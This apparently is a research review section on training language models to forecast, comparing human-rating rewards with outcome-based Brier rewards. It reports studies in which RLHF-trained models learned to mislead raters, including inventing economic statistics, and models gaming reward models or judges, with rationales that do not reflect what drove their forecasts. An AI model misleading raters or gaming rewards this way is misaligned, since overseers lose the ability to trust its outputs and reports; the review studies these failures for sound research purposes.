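*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks with known answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training described above. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

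For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one that imitated judgements people had made without a time limit and one that imitated the preferences of people comparing chatbots on a public website. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because the raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
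|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In one answer to a reading question, the trained model supported the wrong option with invented economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often.

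These results may be largely an artefact. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the table above is weak evidence for it.

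### Selecting for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this kind of selection affects factual accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models set up to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

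The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people would change their minds. In the second experiment, a model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This is close to the best-of-16 calculation, except that the reward model predicted changes of opinion instead of ratings.

For two openly available Llama models, the selection made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Persuasion rose less, by about 0.63 points, for models that companies had already trained extensively. The researchers suggest that the selection has less effect on such models because their replies differ less from one another.

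The amount of information seems to have mattered more for persuasion than whether it was false. Across different styles of persuasion, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the reward model's selections added 1.15 claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points but it became no more persuasive.

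Under the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of these were inaccurate. The averages for all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. (An AI model with web search checked the claims, and its scores correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at .84.)

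The ACE raters liked long, factual rationales too. Training on their ratings could produce forecasts with more factual claims and, if nobody checks them, more false claims. But a political conversation is designed to change someone's mind, and raters looking for weaknesses in a forecast might be harder to impress.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose one message from each pair. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages and on the audience's comments. The models had instructions to remain truthful.

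The next table shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, and how often GPT-4o found false product claims in the trained model's sales pitches or disinformation in its other messages.

| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
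| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%. The increase is real, but it started from a low level and amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Some of the other changes are too small to mean much. If the models wrote one message for each of the 1,024 items in a test set, Qwen's false sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell, and the evidence for that fall is at least as strong as the evidence for most of the increases.

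The audience saw the competing messages but not the product descriptions or news articles behind them, so they couldn't tell that the silicone case in one pitch was made up, or that one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the reported figure was at least 78. Raters of forecasts often can't check the facts either. A rater who doesn't know what X's draft licensing law covers can't penalise a rationale for getting it wrong, so training on the ratings won't discourage the mistake.

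The simulated audience is a weakness, although real people agreed with it in the one case that El and Zou tested. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

### Correcting the reward for length

The simplest remedy is to subtract the part of each rating that length predicts. In the rated ACE rationales, length correlated with accuracy at −.03, so what remains of the ratings would correlate with accuracy at:

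(.07 − .62 × (−.03)) / √(1 − .62²) = .11

Choosing the best of 16 by this corrected rating would raise accuracy by about 0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.12, and leave length unchanged. This is still a calculation from human-written forecasts, not a training result, but the correction takes almost no effort to try.

Even with this correction, a model can exploit other preferences. The ACE ratings correlated with reliance on facts at .64, slightly more than with length. A model that can't raise its reward by writing more words could still raise it by fitting more claims into each sentence, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that some of those claims would be wrong. A developer can look for such exploits by repeating the matched-pair audit on the reward model after each round of training.

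### Rewarding a rubric

The developer can also replace an overall preference with separate rewards for features such as a base rate that a reader can check, specific evidence and a probability that fits the argument. Pan and colleagues describe a related method that rewards each step of the reasoning as the model completes it, so a sound base rate can earn credit even if the next step is wrong.

For forecasts, a developer can also choose the weights using resolved questions. The Explanation Quality Markers use weights chosen this way, and their scores correlated with accuracy at .23 in the rated ACE rationales. By the same calculation, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 would raise accuracy by 0.41 standard deviations, more than three times the gain from using the human ratings.

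That estimate is probably too high for a model in training, because the people who wrote the rationales weren't trying to score well on the markers. The marker with the largest weight is agreement between the rationale and the stated probability. A language model can produce that agreement by first choosing a probability, such as 70%, and then writing an argument for it. This would raise the reward without improving the forecast, and it would weaken the correlation that justified the weight.

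In *CSPF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges that use rubrics with ordinary reward models. They tested them on human preferences that they hadn't used for training. The two rubric judges picked the preferred answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A general-purpose reward model picked it 60% of the time, and a method that combined information from inside three reward models picked it 62% of the time.

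A low score on this test isn't necessarily a fault in a rubric for forecasts. The rubric judges were also small, and the study tested how well the systems judge answers, but not how training on their scores affects a model. The evidence that rubric rewards would improve forecasts is therefore indirect. A rubric also can't reward good qualities that its writer failed to put into words.

### Using expert labels

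Experts can catch errors that other raters miss. Training on expert ratings made one AI judge better at scoring philosophical critiques, but nobody then used that judge to train a model that writes.

ACE showed that ratings by experienced forecasters don't necessarily make a useful reward. A developer should therefore test experts' ratings on resolved forecasts before paying for thousands of them.

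If Aouad and colleagues' square-root pattern holds, the cost of expert ratings is less of an obstacle than it seems, because 10,000 comparisons allow about 89% of the gain in reward that 100,000 allow. A developer who can afford either 100,000 lay comparisons or 10,000 expert ones would lose about a tenth of the achievable gain by choosing the experts. That loss is worth accepting if the experts' preferences follow sound reasoning even slightly better than lay raters' preferences do.

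### Turning open tasks into multiple choice

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to do mostly without a reward model. They took about 20,000 pairs of answers from existing preference data and had the model they were training choose the better answer in each pair. The model received a reward of 1 if it chose the answer recorded as preferred and 0 otherwise. The idea is that a model that learns to recognise better answers will also write better ones.

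Training only on these choices made the model's responses very short, so the researchers added a small amount of ordinary reward-model training. The largest model they trained this way averaged 40.76 points across seven tests of chat, creative writing and following instructions. The same model scored 37.47 after ordinary reward-model training alone and 32.66 before either kind of training. The two trained versions wrote responses of about the same length, so extra length doesn't explain the improvement over ordinary training.

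The form of the training seems to matter. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained the model directly to favour the preferred answer in each pair, it averaged only 33.77. With a model that wasn't designed to reason at length before answering, the multiple-choice method scored only 0.50 points higher than ordinary training.

This method is weak for forecasts because the "correct" choice is still only the one somebody preferred. If most raters chose the dramatic rewrite of the mineral Y answer, the model would earn its reward by choosing it too. A developer could instead have subject experts plant a flaw in one of two otherwise identical rationales, such as a base rate drawn from the wrong countries. The developer would then know in advance which rationale was better, whatever raters liked. Training on such pairs should teach a model to notice those particular flaws, but whether it would then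 forecast better is untested.

### Collecting fresh ratings during training

Ratings collected before training cover only the old model's answers. If the model starts to open every rationale with an impressive but irrelevant table, the reward model's training data may contain no examples of this. The developer can pause training at intervals, have people compare the model's latest answers and add the results to that data.

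New ratings should reveal habits that people dislike but the reward model overrates, though not habits that people like for bad reasons. After several rounds, the raters and the reward model could agree closely that the newest rationales are the best, even if the forecasts are no more accurate than at the start.

It therefore makes sense to set aside some answers for a more careful check each time training pauses. A subject expert can verify every factual claim in 50 rationales from the model before training and 50 from the latest version, without knowing which version wrote each one. If the reward has risen but the share of true claims has fallen, the developer should go back to an earlier version instead of collecting more of the same ratings.

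### What careful ratings can still teach

Despite these problems, the ACE raters mostly preferred the kinds of reasoning that were associated with better forecasts. Training on their ratings would probably encourage such reasoning, as well as extra length. If the ratings were as informative as those in Team Dynamics, the expected gain from choosing the highest-rated of 16 would be 0.34 standard deviations before any correction for luck or length.

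A model can also learn from persuasive text without becoming less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, while persuasiveness hardly changed. This may be because the conversations were better than what the Llama models wrote before. The result suggests that using ratings to pick good examples for a model to imitate has different effects from continually training the model to score higher, though one experiment on politics can't establish that for forecasts.

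Sceptics can point to the ACE newcomers whose training in probability changed how they wrote but hardly affected their accuracy. A language model might likewise learn to cite a base rate without using it in its forecast.

Training on the ratings could make the rationale more useful even if the model's own probability doesn't improve. If the model learns to name the countries behind its 20% base rate, the mining lawyer can check whether they resemble X, and an analyst can change the forecast if they don't. This helps only if the 20% really came from those countries.

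A developer could test both effects by having the trained and untrained versions of a model answer the same new questions. Subject experts could check the rationales immediately, and the developer could calculate Brier scores as the questions resolve. If the two versions answered different questions, reliably detecting a gain of 0.12 standard deviations would take about 1,100 forecasts from each. Using the same questions for both should reduce that number.

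## Training on outcomes instead of ratings

A developer who wants more accurate forecasts can leave out the ratings and reward a model for how closely its forecasts match what happened. For the mineral Y question, the model would write several answers, each ending in a probability that X will restrict exports. Once the outcome is known, software would score each probability against it, and training would make the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

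Some developers wait for the outcome. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, a system in which a model researches open questions and receives its reward after they resolve. Developers can train faster by using events that have already happened but are too recent for the model to know about. In September, for example, a developer can ask a model whose training data end in April to forecast June's events, and score the answers immediately. This works only if nothing the model reads reveals the outcome.

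### Why honest probabilities earn the most

Suppose the evidence supports a probability *q* that X will restrict exports, and the model reports *p*. Its expected Brier score is:

*q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)

The model can't change the last term, *q* × (1 − *q*), which is the average penalty that even a perfect forecaster gets because the outcome is uncertain. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, the model therefore gets the highest average reward by reporting exactly the probability that the evidence supports. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

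Some sensible-looking rewards don't favor accurate probabilities. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a model that gave a probability of *p* to an event with a 30% chance of happening would have an expected penalty of 0.3 × (1 − *p*) + 0.7 × *p*, or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This is smallest when *p* is 0, so the model would learn to give every unlikely event a probability of 0.

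The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also strictly proper, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. When an event happens, a 1% forecast loses twice as much as a 10% forecast under the logarithmic score (4.6 against 2.3), but only about a fifth more under the Brier score (0.98 against 0.81). *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) studies such rules as training rewards, since rules with the same best answer can emphasise different ranges of probability.

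The training method can also undo the incentive to be honest. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Its standard version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that this division can change which probability the model learns to report.

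For example, suppose that 30% is correct and all the answers in a group are close to it. Their Brier scores then vary about 2.3 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so the division shrinks the lesson from events that happen. By the researchers' formula, training now pulls the model towards:

(0.3 / 2.3) / (0.3 / 2.3 + 0.7) = 16%

In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who checked only the share of correct answers would have missed this problem.

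### Four forecasters trained on outcomes

The main systems of 2025 and 2026 differ in where their questions come from and how much research the model does for itself.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models write questions from about 248,000 news articles. Each question requires a short answer, such as the name of a country's next prime minister, and the probability that this answer is right. About 52,000 questions remained after filtering. At one stage, more than 40% of the questions contained their own answers, and a model trained with these questions included became worse at forecasting.

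When the reward was based only on the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence about 40% of the time. That answer earned 0, almost as much as a guess with an accurate 10% confidence, which gained 0.19 if right and lost 0.01 if wrong, for an average of 0.01. The researchers then added one point for every correct answer, which raised the average reward for such a guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so accurate confidence still earns the highest average reward for a given answer. On 302 later questions, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size.

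*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used 5,120 yes-or-no questions and the logarithmic score for training. On 293 questions from Metaculus, training improved the Brier score by 27%. It also reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, from 0.22 to 0.10. But the untrained model's Brier score was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

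In both projects, the developers supplied the news articles. Ye and colleagues instead trained a model to search for its own evidence and forecast the same event on several dates. They made 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events on the prediction market Polymarket. Many of the questions have more than two possible answers, and their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2.

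| Work | Test | Equal probabilities for all answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Metaculus | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Turtel and colleagues | Questions written by AI | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| Ye and colleagues | Forecast-Dojo | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Ye and colleagues | FutureX | 0.680 | 0.612 | 0.528 |

To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave the articles each version found to other models. The untrained model's score improved by 0.016 when it read the trained model's articles instead of its own. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither read any. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and part of it came from making better forecasts without evidence.

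Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model to search, using 2,113 Polymarket questions and the Brier score. On 265 new questions, it scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of four commercial models they tested. That is a tie. If the two models' scores differed by about 0.1 on a typical question, reliably detecting a gap of 0.002 would take:

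7.85 × (0.1 / 0.002)² = about 20,000 questions

Both models also did slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, while the market's prices scored 0.189. The researchers left out questions that the market considered nearly settled, and the models couldn't see the prices. The stronger results are that training cut the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and that the model matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost.

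### When an AI model decides who was right

Some of these rewards still depend on an AI judge. In Chandak and colleagues' system, the judge decides whether a free-form answer means the same as the recorded one, for example whether "Geoffrey Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". The training and testing judges agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found that the judges were right at least 95% of the time. Matching answers is much easier than rating a rationale, but the model could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, perhaps by giving answers vague enough to pass.

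Turtel and colleagues' judge only uses later news to decide what happened and never sees the forecasts, so the model can't persuade it. The model could still learn how the judge tends to classify events. If the judge always counted a new export tax as a restriction, the model would learn to include the chance of a tax, as well as a ban, when forecasting restrictions.

### What happens to the rationale

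Apart from small penalties for bad formatting, these rewards depend only on the final answer and its probability. But Turtel and colleagues' training changes how likely the model is to write each word that led to the forecast, so a good forecast can reinforce bad reasoning, just as a good rating can.

A forecast that Afifi and colleagues publish in full illustrates this. Their trained model estimated the probability that Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. Partway through, its estimate was 8%, and it listed the result of Trump's election as an uncertainty, although it had information up to June 2026. It then found an article about current negotiations and raised its estimate to 75%. After reading that the talks went through mediators, it settled on 20%. The question resolved as "no", which gave the forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.04. If that score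 had beaten those of the model's other attempts in training, the reward would have reinforced the confusion about the election along with the sensible point about mediators.

Such mistakes may be hard to remove with outcome rewards. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by AI models at 30 open Polymarket questions. The models picked the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. A reward based on those outcomes would have done little to discourage the errors, though the sample of questions was small and counting right answers ignores how good the probabilities were.

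*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) found a partial link between reasoning and accuracy. After each question resolved, AI agents listed the events that had led to the outcome and the articles that reported them. When models searched for evidence and mapped causes, 63% of the sources behind correct forecasts were on this list, compared with 48% for incorrect ones. When they searched without mapping causes, the figures were 64% and 62%. The lists are imperfect, since human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 events they checked.

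Training on outcomes can also leave a model with reasoning that no longer explains its answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle. To test whether the reasoning mattered, they cut it off at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same however early the cut, the model isn't relying on what it writes. They also tested whether another model could reach the same answer from the reasoning alone, without seeing the question. After training, the main model they studied relied less on its reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 17 its reasoning became less sufficient for the other model to reach the same answer.

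Rewarding either quality alongside correctness reversed the decline without lowering accuracy. Developers of forecasting models could try the same thing, but puzzles have definite solutions, while a forecaster may reasonably start with a good estimate that further reasoning barely changes.

The most direct evidence on forecasting comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, which studied two models trained on outcomes. When the researchers made the larger model answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, and its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. With the smaller model, they removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

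The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing its wording, so they could have missed a small but important edit. They also didn't run these tests on the same models before training, so outcome rewards may not have caused the results. When they inserted a misleading article, the model usually relied on it and cited it. The model's rationales therefore often show what influenced the forecast, but readers can't count on this.

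A rationale that shows no sign of hidden knowledge is not good evidence that the model didn't use any. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models simulating ignorance of past events with models that had no information about them. The gap between the two was largest for models trained to reason at length, although their written reasoning showed the fewest signs of hidden knowledge.

Two other companies' models forecast slightly better, by 0.011 and 0.012, when they used articles found by Ye and colleagues' trained model instead of its untrained version. At least part of what the trained model learned was therefore useful to other models. It is still unknown whether outcome training improves the explanation itself.

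### From short forecasts to policy and scenarios

No study seems to have tested whether outcome training improves policy analyses or long-range scenarios. Chandak and colleagues left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Their training made forecasts about events up to 2028 more consistent with one another, by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong. The model's confidence also became better calibrated on general knowledge and science questions, which suggests that it learned something broader than how to predict news events.

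Skills don't always transfer, even between similar tasks. In the same project, training only on free-form questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus, so the researchers added 2,000 yes-or-no questions. When Ye and colleagues applied the project's training method to their own starting model and then let it search for evidence, its score improved on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, where lower scores are better. They suggest the model searched too little because it had learned from articles chosen for it.

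Another obstacle is the short time span of the questions. Turtel and colleagues' questions resolved within days or weeks, and Afifi and colleagues' within 90 days. Over such short periods, predicting little change is usually right. A model that learned to expect as little change over decades would be a poor guide to how a mineral cartel might develop by 2050.

Rewarding accurate forecasts can teach a model the wrong thing about policy. A model rewarded for forecasting what follows a stockpile will learn how often restrictions follow, not whether the stockpile causes or prevents them.

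### A mixed design

Outcome rewards are trustworthy but cover few tasks, while ratings cover almost any text but may reward the wrong things. A developer could combine them by using resolved questions to correct the raters, who then score answers to unresolved ones. The raters could be people or an AI judge:

1. The model answers about 1,000 questions that have resolved since its training data ended. Raters who don't know the outcomes score each rationale with a rubric and give their own probability for each event.
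2. The developer works out which rubric scores went with accurate forecasts and weights them accordingly. If events that the raters put at 20% happened 30% of the time, the developer also corrects the raters' 20% to 30%.
3. In training, resolved questions earn the Brier reward. Unresolved ones earn a reward based on the weighted rubric and on how close the model's probability is to the raters' corrected one.
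4. As more questions resolve, the developer repeats the fitting with the model's latest answers.

The derivation above explains why, if the raters' corrected probability *r* is right, the developer can use (*p* − *r*)² as the penalty without waiting for the outcome. With *r* at 25%, the penalty is 0.0025 for the original mineral Y answer (30%) and 0.2025 for the job-advertisement answer (70%).

This is unfair if the 70% answer is right and the raters have missed something. The raters should therefore see the evidence from all the model's answers before giving their own probability, and a subject expert should check the surprising claims.

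In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tried a similar substitute, rewarding a small model for matching the prices of 512 actively traded Polymarket questions. The trained model came closer to those prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. This shows that a model can learn from another forecast, but it doesn't show that the model will predict events better.

A second experiment in the thesis shows why a developer might want such a substitute. Levy trained a model on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, he randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0, so that an answer of 30 had a 30% chance of becoming 100 and otherwise became 0. In one run the model learned almost as well as if it had the real answers, but in another it learned little more than the answer format. When there are few outcomes to train on, they can be too noisy for a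 model to learn much from them.

The best evidence for training on rubric scores comes from Chai and colleagues, who trained a model entirely on an AI judge's ratings and tested it on real events. Without access to the outcomes, the judge scored each stage of the research on the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the basis for the probabilities and the accuracy of the model's notes. A fabricated fact or similarly serious error set the reward for the whole stage to −1. The model's Brier score improved from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, where the market scored 0.134.

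These ratings improved accuracy, though not under every training method. With GRPO, the scores were 0.176 and 0.160. When the judge gave the whole attempt one score instead of scoring each stage, the ForecastBench score barely changed under one training method (0.198 to 0.197). The researchers weighted all five qualities equally and did not compare their reward with one based on outcomes. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with human ratings, or with weights fitted to outcomes as in the mixed design.

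Karvetski and colleagues' Explanation Quality Markers show that such fitting is possible for human rationales. When training a model, the markers' weights would need regular updating, because the model can learn to display them without forecasting better.

### What would show that the mixed design works

A developer can test it by treating some resolved questions as if they were unresolved. Questions that took less than three months to resolve would supply the outcome rewards and correct the raters. Questions that took about a year would receive only ratings, and a separate team would keep their outcomes hidden. The developer would train three copies of the same model:

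| Copy | Reward on short questions | Reward on year-long questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Brier score | None |
| Ordinary ratings | Brier score | Uncorrected ratings |
| Mixed design | Brier score | Ratings corrected with outcomes |

All three would then forecast new questions with year-long horizons, preferably ones still open when training ends, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends. The mixed copy would have to beat the outcomes-only copy to show that the ratings improve accuracy, and beat the copy trained on ordinary ratings to show that correcting the raters helps. If two copies' Brier scores typically differ by 0.2 on a question, detecting an average improvement of 0.02 takes about 800 questions.

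The developer should also check whether ratings still predict accuracy among the trained model's new answers. If the average rating has risen but ratings no longer correlate with accuracy, the model has learned to satisfy the raters. To test the rationales, the developer can remove the evidence they cite and see whether the forecasts change.

Policy analysis needs a different test because its claims are causal. The model could predict the results of randomised trials before they are published. If a trial gives a subsidy to randomly chosen firms, for instance, researchers can measure the subsidy's effect. Trials can't settle whether a national stockpile would deter X, but better predictions across many of them would be some evidence that the training had improved causal reasoning. No comparable test exists for the 2050 scenario, and success on year-long questions would be only weak evidence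 that the ratings work over 25 years.
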